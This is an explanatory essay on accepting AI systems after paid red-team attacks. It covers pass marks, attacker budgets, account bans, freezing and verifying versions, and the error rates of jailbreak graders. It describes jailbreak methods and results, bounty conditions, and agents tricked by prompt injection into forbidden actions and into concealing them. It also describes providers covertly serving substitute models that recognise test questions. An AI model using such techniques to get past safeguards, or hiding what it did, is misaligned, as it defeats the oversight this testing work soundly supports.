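# Acceptance testing of AI systems by paid red teams: fixed budgets, what a pass shows, and when to test again

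## What it means to accept an AI system after a paid attack

Acceptance testing by a paid red team is a way to decide whether an AI system is fit to release or buy. The owner writes down something the system must never do, pays a group of people a fixed sum to try to make the system do it, and accepts the system if they fail. A prospective buyer can do the same before signing a contract. The method combines the acceptance test, a familiar step in buying software, with the staged attack, which comes from military exercises and computer security.

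Suppose an online shop lets an AI assistant handle refunds. Customers write to it in a chat window, and it can look up their orders and send money back without human approval. The shop tunes the assistant every week on the ratings customers leave after a chat. The shop most fears an unauthorised refund, meaning one that its own policy doesn't allow. Before launch, it sets aside $60,000 to find out how hard such a refund is to get.

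The people hired to attack the system are the red team. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, defines a red team as a group that simulates an adversary to attempt attacks. Three freelancers paid to pose as dishonest customers would qualify. They try to get past the safeguards, which are the measures that block misuse: training the model to refuse improper requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning abusive accounts. For example, a filter might stop any payout on an order number that doesn't exist.

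A jailbreak is an input, usually in ordinary language, that gets a model past the restrictions its developers placed on it. Somebody who talks a cooking chatbot into writing a football report has jailbroken it, though without doing any harm. An exploitable route is a repeatable way to make the system do what the test forbids. A refund that the assistant granted once by fluke and nobody can obtain again isn't a route. A route doesn't need a jailbreak. If the assistant paid out twice whenever a customer pressed the button twice, the shop would lose money without anyone having jailbroken the assistant. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's in-house red team, argues more generally that the model is usually one component of a larger system, and that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several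 parts of it.

The attack budget is everything the red team may use, including money, hours and queries to the system. The pass mark is the written condition for accepting the system. At its crudest, the shop's pass mark would be that the red team finds no exploitable route before the $60,000 runs out.

The shop has to set its pass mark before the attack starts. Suppose it waits, and the red team finds a route that works one time in five and yields $15. With a launch date booked, somebody will argue that this hardly counts. They may be right, but a pass mark chosen then depends as much on the shop's willingness to delay as on the assistant's resistance. The shop also needs to require that the assistant grant legitimate refunds, because an assistant that refused every refund request would pass and be useless. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends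 mixing in harmless requests to catch this kind of false robustness.

### Open-ended red teaming and benchmarks

Much red teaming of AI systems has no pass mark. A company gives testers access and broad instructions, and they look for anything interesting. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this unstructured red-teaming. In structured red-teaming, testers follow a written specification of which categories of attack to try, how many attempts to make in each, how hard the attempts should be, and how to judge whether a response is a failure. An acceptance test needs much of the same specification, plus a decision that depends on the result.

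The difference between an exploratory exercise and an acceptance test matters most when the red team finds something unexpected. Suppose the shop's red team never gets an unauthorised refund but notices that the assistant will tell one customer another customer's address. In an exploratory exercise, that might be the most important finding. It would not change the verdict of the acceptance test as written, though the shop would be foolish to launch before fixing it. Open-ended work therefore belongs earlier, while the owner is still learning what could go wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe break-fix cycles, which are repeated rounds of attack and repair. An acceptance test makes most sense once those rounds have stopped adding items to the list of things that must not happen.

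A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. The shop could keep 500 old refund requests, each with the correct decision attached, and run every candidate assistant through them in an afternoon. This costs little and tests every candidate in the same way, which is hard to do with human attackers because they change tactics from one target to the next. But stored questions can't adapt to the assistant's answers, as a person does by thinking about a refusal and trying something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure only the kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, whereas people attacking a particular product in its own setting can find new ones.

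People use "red-teaming" for many kinds of AI testing. In August 2023, thousands of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to test eight language models, with tasks ranging from making a model confidently state a wrong sum to extracting a fake credit card number. The organisers called it a red-team competition. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after the event, traces the term to Cold War simulations in which red stood for the enemy, and then to computer security, where a red team tries to break into a building or a network. Some experts thought that attacking a model through its prompts was closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming. CSET itself objected that people were applying the term to every sort of AI testing.

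The definition of red-teaming was still unsettled when CSET held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some disagreed, and they acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. Testers often used the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means probing a system to learn what it can do. According to the workshop summary, audiences often take a company's promise to red-team a model for safety as a guarantee that the model is safe, when the company is only promising to measure its safety.

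Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning protection only for show. More recently, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* and found that reporting is still inconsistent. The practitioners did agree that a report should include the threat model (who is attacking, and to what end), the details of the method, the harms found, and information that helps someone fix them. A vendor who describes an assistant as "red-teamed" tells a buyer very little without also saying who attacked it, what they were after and how long they kept at it.

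### How safes get their ratings

*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) starts from the premise that even the best safe can be penetrated. For decades, the safe trade has distinguished safes by how long an opening should take, what resources it requires and what evidence it leaves behind.

The American standard, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), sorts safes into classes named for the attack they resist. A TL-15 safe resists tools for 15 minutes, and a TRTL-30 safe resists tools and cutting torches for 30 minutes. Testers attack only the door and front face in both classes. A safe in the highest class, TXTL-60X6, resists tools, torches and explosives for an hour, and testers can attack its body as well as its door.

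American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a seller's page, describes the TL-15 test. Two skilled testers study the manufacturer's drawings and then get 15 minutes of net working time, counted only while they have tools on the safe. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, and otherwise it passes. A round hole of that size is a little over 2¾ inches across, and most people would struggle to get a hand through it. The test has all the elements of the shop's bargain, and anybody can check the fail condition with a ruler.

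A safe rated for fifteen minutes may last longer in the field. Blaze explains that the test favors the attacker, who works in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market. Some US government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced attack, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or longer. But the rating doesn't guarantee a minimum, because a better tool, unknown at the time of the test, could cut the time substantially. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another.

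A safe's rating against one kind of attack doesn't carry over to other kinds. According to Blaze, someone practised in manipulation can open the locks on many formidable-looking safes without leaving a trace. Manipulation means working out the combination from small cues in the dial. Careful buyers therefore specify how much effort a safe must withstand for each kind of attack. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the 2002 edition of *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, a rule on storing controlled drugs, called for a safe that could withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation.

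### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Timing an attack works less well for software, because an attack that takes seconds may need months of preparation. Common Criteria, an international scheme under which governments recognise one another's security certificates for IT products, handles this by scoring attacks. Under its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators list the ways someone might attack the product, test them where necessary, and give each one points based on what it requires of the attacker.

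| Factor | Lowest score | Intermediate scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and use the weakness | up to a day: 0 | up to a week: 1; a month: 4; two months: 7 | over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0 | proficient: 3; expert: 6 | several experts in different fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited: 0 | easy: 1; moderate: 4 | difficult: 10 |
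| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | several bespoke kinds: 9 |

The factors can substitute for one another to some extent (an expert needs less time), and evaluators count the combination with the lower score. A total of 0 to 9 points puts an attack within reach of an attacker with "Basic" potential. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High. The developer declares in advance which level of attacker the product should withstand, and the product fails if even one attack at or below that level succeeds. For example, if the declared level is High and an evaluator breaks the product with a 21-point attack, the product fails and has shown resistance only to Moderate attackers.

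Common Criteria gives the example of a system whose users choose a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7-6-5-4. In the worst case everyone picks four digits, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after subtracting the 14 runs. A terminal locks for an hour at the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. Finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The attacker needs no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment. The attack scores a single point, and the evaluators don't consider the mechanism worth a rating.

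The refund assistant would do rather badly on this table. Anyone can reach it from a browser, so equipment scores 0, and so does access unless the shop watches for and bans suspicious accounts. An expert who needed two months and used only public information would score 6 + 7 = 13, which is Enhanced-Basic. The assistant could therefore claim to withstand only Basic attackers, which seems harsh given what two months of an expert's time costs. By the methodology's own account, its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology.

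A product can also pass with a known vulnerability. If the only working attack requires more resources than the declared attacker has, evaluators record the flaw as a residual vulnerability and still pass the product.

### An attacker and an effort

For both safes and software, a pass refers to a particular attacker and a particular amount of effort. Buyers of a TL-15 safe don't assume it is invulnerable. For the shop, a pass would mean that a team with specified skills and access spent $60,000 and found no repeatable way to get an unauthorised refund. This would fall well short of proving that no such way exists.

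The description of the attacker has to match the risk being tested. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a review of 23 red-teaming resources, warns that a tool built around the wrong attacker can mislead. In its example, tricking an office assistant into emailing out confidential files shows little about whether the same assistant might wreck infrastructure with no attacker involved. Likewise, testers posing as fraudsters would tell the shop little about refunds that honest customers receive by mistake.

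Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker stands to gain. If a $60,000 search finds a way to obtain a $40 refund, the attack can be repeated. The $60,000 should therefore be compared with everything a thief could collect before the shop noticed, or everything a thousand people could collect after one of them posted the method, rather than with a single refund. ETSI cautions developers about this spread. As attackers refine and share their methods, an unchanged product that once withstood attackers of High potential may later withstand only those of Basic potential.

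Unlike a safe, which stays the same after it passes its test, the refund assistant is retuned every week. The tuning uses ratings from customers, who presumably rate the assistant higher when it gives them a refund.

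## Fixing the system version and the attacker it must withstand

The refund assistant changes every week, so the shop needs a dated description of it before anyone attacks it. Otherwise the shop could spend $60,000 and not know which version had withstood the attacks. The shop also needs to decide what kind of attacker the assistant should withstand. Before work starts, the shop and the red team agree on a scoping document that covers the system version, the attacker, the harm to prevent and anything the test leaves out.

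The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a wider procedure that such a document fits into. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. They can include measures that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, measures that keep attackers from reaching it at all, and measures that keep both working over time.
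3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example by red-teaming them together or one at a time. Third parties should collect this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards, now and later.

The scoping document covers the first two steps. Under the fifth step, the developer would need a plan for reassessment as well as a good test result.

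### The harm

UK AISI suggests starting from the owner's existing policies. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with a model becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop them. The shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return unworn goods, so the assistant must not pay any refund on a return after day 30, however the customer asks.

Suppose the policy also refunds any parcel under $50 that a customer reports as lost. A tester would get a refund on the first day by lying about a parcel, but the same lie would work on a human clerk, so the shop would learn only about its policy, not its assistant. The shop can avoid this by counting a refund as unauthorised only if the refund breaks a written rule or contradicts the order records, such as a courier's note of a signature.

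### The attacker's means

The document should state the attacker's skill, money, time and access. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through an imaginary developer's argument that its safeguards keep risk low. Their attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. They count only attempts that take the novice more than two weeks. The red team must have at least the novice's resources, and its members should be more competent on average than such novices.

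Erring upwards is safer. If the testers are stronger than the real attackers, the shop may repair a flaw that nobody would have exploited, but if they are weaker, it may launch an assistant that real attackers can use to steal from it.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for help with weapons, show how much the choice of attacker matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes bounties offered for attacks on several versions. Against one version, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in about the detail an unguarded model would give. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. If the pass mark had been "no universal jailbreak", whether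 this version passed would have depended on which group the developer hired.

A real attacker can have advantages over testers that are easy to overlook. A dishonest customer may have years of genuine purchases, while testers with new accounts might never reach the part of the assistant that handles old orders. The customer can also wait for the January sales, when staff are busy, but the red team has only until its contract ends. The shop can partly make up for a short contract by giving testers information, such as the system instructions (the standing text that tells the model how to behave).

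AI companies have given government testers much of this. For UK AISI's work on biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that non-public tooling and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both bodies access at various stages of a model's development. Early access helps developers find flaws while they are easy to fix, but each result applies to the stage the testers saw.

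Generous access makes the findings harder to interpret. If an attack depends on knowing the exact setting of the fraud filter, an ordinary customer might need months to discover that setting, or might find it by chance in an afternoon. The red team should therefore record what access each attack relied on, much as Common Criteria scores inside knowledge separately.

### Account bans

Banning accounts slows real attackers but makes a test less informative. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and that the results become more volatile. They propose two evaluations instead.

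In the main evaluation, the system doesn't ban anyone. It tells testers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds time to their scores for each ban, which gives them a reason to avoid triggering one. In a separate "ban evaluation", another team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts, which shows how much time to add. Experts judge the methods that would be illegal to try. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks.

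Suppose a tester finds a way to obtain unauthorised refunds after 30 hours and would have lost 12 accounts to bans in that time. If the second team needed two and a half hours to replace an account, the adjusted figure is 30 + 12 × 2.5 = 60 hours. This assumes that attackers make their own replacements. If they can buy ready-made accounts for $10 each, replacing all 12 would cost $120 and take hardly any time, so the shop should keep the raw figure next to the adjusted one.

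### What identifies a version

A model's name isn't enough to identify a system version. The shop needs an inventory of everything that could affect whether an attack works. For the fourteenth weekly version of the refund assistant, it might look like this:

| Part of the version | Entry for version 14 |
|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | Vendor's dated base model, with the shop's tuning run 14 |
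| System instructions | File of 2 March |
| Filters and thresholds | Order-number check on; a fraud score above 0.80 blocks the payout |
| Tools and permissions | Can read orders and pay up to $200 per order |
| Retrieved documents | Refund policy of 2 March |
| Memory | Keeps notes on each customer for 90 days |
| Reasoning level | Medium |
| Output limit | 600 words per reply |
| Account enforcement | Three suspicious claims in 30 days lock an account |
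| Feedback loop | Tuned on ratings up to 1 March; tuning now paused |

Thresholds are easy to leave out because they look like minor settings. Cunningham and colleagues set their filters' thresholds by measuring how often the filters flagged ordinary chats in a public collection, and for several systems they aimed for a rate of 0.1%. A looser threshold would annoy fewer users but let more attacks through. If a manager at the shop raised the fraud threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 to shorten a queue of complaints, the protection would weaken even though the model had not changed.

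Reasoning level, meaning how much a model works through a problem before answering, can also affect the result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models for FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They listed the level used for each and noted that higher levels generally make models harder to jailbreak. If a shop tested at a high level and then deployed at a low one to save money, its test result would overstate the deployed system's security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but runs with extra parallel computation. OpenAI treats most safety results for one as good evidence about the other, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk.

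Two users can also enter the same prompt and face different safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, the company may move a suspicious account into a more restrictive configuration, while verified security professionals can get more permissive access. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, so that the model can be adjusted for users the company flags as potentially high-risk. A red team using flagged accounts could therefore be attacking a stricter system than a new customer would encounter. The testers should have the least restricted kind of account the attacker could plausibly get.

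*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends judging safeguards for each major deployment configuration rather than once per model. If the shop gave its phone app a $500 payout limit, the app would need its own inventory, and a pass for the website wouldn't cover the app.

### Freezing the version

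Freezing means that nobody changes anything in the inventory until the test is over. The simplest way for the shop to do this is to test a separate copy of the assistant, connected to a dummy payment account and cut off from the weekly tuning. Some parts of the copy will still change, such as its memory, which will collect notes on the testers. The shop therefore freezes the rule for keeping notes rather than the notes.

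Suppose the red team obtains a repeatable unauthorised refund after spending $35,000, an engineer fixes the flaw overnight, and the remaining $25,000 turns up nothing. Version 14 has then failed, and version 15 has withstood a $25,000 search. Reporting this as $60,000 of attacks and one repaired flaw would overstate how thoroughly version 15 was tested, because the repair may have opened a new hole that the first $35,000 of attacks could not have found.

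Something similar happened with GPT-5.5. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration issue. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak found in separate external campaigns. This is decent evidence that the repairs stopped known attacks, but weaker evidence about what another six hours of expert work would have found.

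An owner who learns of a serious hole in a live product should repair it without waiting for the three-week test to end, while testing continues on the frozen copy. Testing a frozen copy also leaves out the benefit of defences that depend on quick changes. For example, the imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. They suggest assessing this rapid patching separately, as with bans. The shop's weekly tuning shouldn't count as a defence of this kind, because it aims at better ratings and might make fraud easier.

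### Checking that the deployed system is the tested one

The shop learns little about its customers' assistant from testing a frozen version if the two differ. Some differences are easy to prevent. Vendors often offer a model under a general name, which they can later point at a newer model, and under dated names, which keep referring to the same model. The shop can use a dated name, which is called pinning. For the files it controls, the shop can record a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one comma does. Comparing hashes would show whether somebody had edited the system instructions, provided the shop computes them from the files the live assistant actually loads.

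The shop can't hash weights that stay on the vendor's computers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the possibility that a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises. A provider might save money by serving a quantised model, which stores its weights less precisely, and this could affect safety. Customers usually see only the model's answers, and a dishonest provider could recognise questions from a known test or mix the real model's answers with a substitute's. Statistical tests on the answers alone catch some of these tricks but miss others. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, give stronger guarantees where the provider reveals them.

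In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare the provider's model with an authentic copy that the tester runs locally. In simplified form, the tester sends one question to the provider, collects 99 answers from the local copy, and ranks all 100 by a numerical score. If both are the same model, the provider's answer is equally likely to land in any position. Over 200 questions, it should land in the top ten about 20 times, and landing there 45 times would be very unlikely by chance. Zhu and colleagues found that their test detected quantised, fine-tuned and substituted models more reliably than earlier methods when the number of queries was limited. It also avoids query patterns that a dishonest provider could spot.

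Such a test can also flag an honest provider, because providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways that slightly shift its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) corrects for an overall shift in the randomness of the answers, counts those that still look atypical, and compares the count with what a range of legitimate set-ups would produce.

For many buyers, the larger obstacle is that the vendor doesn't release the weights, so they have no authentic copy. The shop could instead save several hundred answers during the acceptance test and compare later answers with them. This would probably catch a wholesale replacement, but I expect it would miss a small change that affects only rare requests, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

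None of these checks covers the connections between the parts. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that "infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks", and that even a perfect classifier is useless if it is misconfigured. Suppose the shop's fraud filter takes too long to answer on a busy evening, and the payment system treats a missing answer as approval. Every hash would match, but the assistant would be paying out with no filter. To catch this, the shop needs end-to-end checks. Staff use the same chat window as customers to send requests that the assistant should block, at both busy and quiet hours, and then check the payment records to see whether any money moved.

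### What the test leaves out

Excluding some types of request from a test can decide its result. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's attacks on leading models, Davies compares attempts to jailbreak one model for different purposes. The team needed about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes the thirtyfold difference to companies' dedicated work on a small set of requests. A test limited to biology would have made the model look much more resistant to attack than a test that excluded biology.

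Progress over time also depends on which requests are in scope. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

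A vendor's impressive results on biological weapons should therefore give the shop little reassurance about refund fraud, which is unlikely to be among the few dangers the vendor has focused on. A bounty limited to one of the vendor's other products should also give it little reassurance.

Methods of attack can be out of scope too. Timm and colleagues sent each model prepared messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses and didn't test models working as agents with tools. These limits made it feasible to compare many models, but they wouldn't suit the refund assistant, which has a payment tool and will face customers who try again after a refusal.

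### A scoping page for the refund assistant

With these decisions made, the shop's scoping page could read as follows:

The assistant must not pay a refund that breaks the policy of 2 March or contradicts the order records. The attackers it must withstand are two or three people who sell refund tricks online. They can write simple programs, have $5,000 and three months of evenings, and know only what a customer could find out. The red team has at least those skills, an attack budget of $60,000, and accounts with a year or more of orders. Its members may read the system instructions, and for each attack they note which of these advantages they used. The test copy reports when it would have locked an account but doesn't lock it, and a second team measures the time and money needed to replace an account. The test covers only version 14 in the website chat, as listed in the inventory, and nobody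 changes that version during the test. Any repair creates a new version with its own record of money spent and attacks found. To check on launch day that the live system is the tested version, an engineer compares the model name and file hashes with the inventory, then uses the live chat window to send 40 requests that should fail. The test excludes stolen staff passwords, break-ins at the payment company, leaks of customer data, mistaken refunds to honest customers, and false ratings meant to influence the weekly tuning.

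Leaks of customer data need a separate test, and the shop's ordinary security staff can deal with stolen passwords. Excluding false ratings is harder to defend, because a dishonest customer can leave ratings as easily as anyone else. The shop excludes them because a frozen copy doesn't learn from ratings, so testers would have nothing to attack. But once the weekly tuning restarts, customers will be using a version that the red team never tested.

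## Writing the pass mark and grading the attacks

The scoping page forbids unauthorised refunds but doesn't define when the red team has won, so the pass mark has to do that in advance. It has to cover, for example, a trick that gets a refund one time in ten, or one that works every time but only on running shoes. Somebody then has to grade each attempt against the pass mark.

The more a pass mark requires of the attacker, the easier it is for the system to pass, and it is easy to get this backwards when writing the mark.

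### How often, and on how many requests

Failing a system on a single successful attack is sensible where one failure does lasting damage, such as publishing a customer database. Even then, the result depends on how many tries the testers get. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to make AI agents break their own rules. The organisers later replayed a selection of the successful attacks against 19 models. With one query per forbidden behaviour, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, which a dishonest customer can usually make, most models came close to 100%.

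The shop can absorb an occasional wrong $40 refund, so it counts an attack only if it can be repeated. Developers worried about weapons usually also require a jailbreak to work on many different questions, because somebody building a weapon would have many, and getting an answer to only one would save little work.

For Anthropic's bounty programs, Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. FAR.AI uses 72 requests in each domain, and Timm and colleagues count a universal jailbreak when one attack succeeds on at least 54 of them (75%).

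Six out of eight is also 75%, but luck affects the result more when the list is short. Suppose an attack works on half of all possible requests in a domain. On eight requests picked at random, it would succeed on six or more about 14% of the time, while on 72 it would practically never reach 54. Bounty hunters also know the eight questions and can rework an attack until the model answers six of them, so the attack may not work on other questions. FAR.AI's attacks were not tuned to particular requests, which avoids this problem but makes them weaker evidence of what a persistent person could achieve.

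OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required more of attackers, who had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept those conditions but cut the list to five questions. OpenAI set these conditions for awarding a prize, not for deciding whether to release a model. If a developer used the 2026 conditions as a pass mark, a model would pass even if one prompt reliably extracted four of the five answers.

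Breadth matters much less to the shop. A thief who can get refunds only on running shoes will buy running shoes.

### How much detail counts

Anthropic and FAR.AI score answers against a rubric, a list of the points that a harmful answer would contain. Anthropic builds its rubrics from the answers of models without safeguards. If such a model covers 20 points, a jailbroken answer must cover 10 to count. This measures how much the safeguards hold back, which is not quite the same as how dangerous the answer is. If next year's model without safeguards covered 40 points, the same 10-point answer would no longer count, though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

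FAR.AI uses three automated graders, all running on the model GPT-5.4-mini, and each gives a score from 0 to 1:

- Compliance, meaning how fully the answer does what the attacker asked. It must score at least 0.75.
- Relevance, meaning whether the answer addresses the attacker's actual goal. It must also score at least 0.75.
- Rubric fulfilment, meaning the share of the listed harmful points that the answer contains. It must score at least 0.5, a lower bar because the lists are deliberately broad.

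An attempt succeeds only if it meets all three criteria. Timm and colleagues don't check whether the answers are accurate, so a detailed recipe that would fail in practice can still count as a success.

Human graders need the same decisions written down. FAR.AI's labellers rejected answers that were generic or hedged. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated graders, the labellers counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, even if the code in the answer wouldn't run. The two groups could therefore grade the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

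### What grading errors do to the decision

To check the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. In the final count, 354 weren't jailbreaks, and the graders wrongly flagged 8 of them, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. The other 246 were real jailbreaks, and the graders missed 58 of them, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. The false-negative rate was 33% in biology (20 of 60) and 11% in cyber.

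Those figures include a second review of the 84 responses on which graders and labellers first disagreed. Reviewers saw the request and the response but neither verdict, and they sided with the graders on 18. This is a good way to settle disputes, but it can only lower the graders' measured error rates, because nobody reread the cases where grader and labeller agreed and might both have been wrong. Every real jailbreak in the sample came from Grok 4.3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the check doesn't show how often the graders would miss a jailbreak of the more resistant models.

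In an acceptance test, a false positive can get a sound system rejected. This wastes time and may lead to a needless repair, but somebody who reads the flagged chat can catch the mistake. A false negative can get a flawed system accepted, and nobody has a reason to reread a chat that the grader marked as a failed attack.

The pass mark determines how much each kind of grading error matters. If one success were enough to fail a system, a false-positive rate of 2.3% would produce about 23 false alarms in every 1,000 harmless responses, and hardly any system would pass a long test. FAR.AI's mark of 54 successes out of 72 almost removes this problem, unless the grader misreads the same kind of answer every time, but it makes missed successes much more serious. If graders miss 23.6% of successes, an attack that works on every request will score about 55 on average, barely above the mark. In biology,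 where they miss a third, the same attack would average 48 and usually fall short.

That calculation spreads the misses evenly, which is probably too pessimistic. The graders may recognise a full answer more easily than a borderline one, and ten biology jailbreaks did clear the pass mark on Grok 4.3. Still, a result of "no universal jailbreaks in biology" is weaker than it sounds. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. I think that is a fair defence of a ranking, but it doesn't help an owner who must decide whether to accept a single system.

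### How many reported successes are real

Even a fairly accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms if real successes are rare. Let b be the base rate (the share of attempts that truly succeed), s the sensitivity (the share of true successes that the grader flags) and f the false-positive rate. Then:

share of reported successes that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) suggest s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 as rough values for simple graders that look for telltale phrases. In one of their tests, most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

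In 10,000 attempts at a base rate of 1%, the grader would flag 90 of the 100 real successes, but also 2,970 of the 9,900 failures. Its precision, the share of flagged attempts that are real successes, would be 90 out of 3,060, or about 3%. At the same base rate, the precision of FAR.AI's graders would be about 25%. It was 96% in the labelled sample, where 41% of the responses were real jailbreaks. A grader's precision on a validation set therefore can't be carried over to a test where successes are much rarer.

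Noumi and colleagues recommend passing the flagged attempts to a second grader. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, it would raise the share of flagged attempts that are real successes from 3% to about 20% in the example. This works only if the two graders make different mistakes, and two prompts to the same model often make the same ones. The second grader would also reject 13 or 14 of the 90 real successes that the first one flagged, which matters for acceptance because the pair would miss nearly a quarter of all real successes. Having people read everything the first grader flags would be safer, if the shop can afford it.

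Changing the grader can change the result substantially. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of what it flagged was harmful. Three small general-purpose models caught 6%, 17% and 65%. Gao didn't tune their prompts, so better prompts or larger models might close much of the gap. Multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision corrects for false alarms but, as Gao points out, not for misses.

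Schwinn and colleagues tested four specialised graders against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than a coin flip. People labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals and made the task harder than usual. But the result of an acceptance test is likely to depend on hard cases like these. On some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One attack, which can sample up to 10,000 responses per request, appeared to be the strongest of those compared on one model, but it ranked last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

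Some attempts can't be graded, perhaps because the connection dropped or the provider blocked the reply. Noumi and colleagues found that red-teaming software often records these as failed attacks. This makes the system look safer than it is, particularly if the provider tends to block replies in which an attack was working. Suppose the shop's chat crashes just after the assistant approves a refund. The transcript ends without a confirmation, but the money has gone. "Could not be graded" should be a separate result, and the shop should find out what happened before it counts the attempt as a successful or failed attack.

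### Grading refunds and settling disputes

The shop can check the dummy payment account, which gives it an advantage over somebody grading advice about weapons. An attack succeeded if the assistant paid, even if it also politely refused, and failed if it paid nothing, even if it wrote "your refund is on its way".

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition that graded agents in a similar way. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a model scored the agent's visible reply, for example on whether it concealed what had happened. An attack had to meet both conditions to count as a success. The shop should drop the condition on the reply, because it loses the money whether or not the assistant hides the payment.

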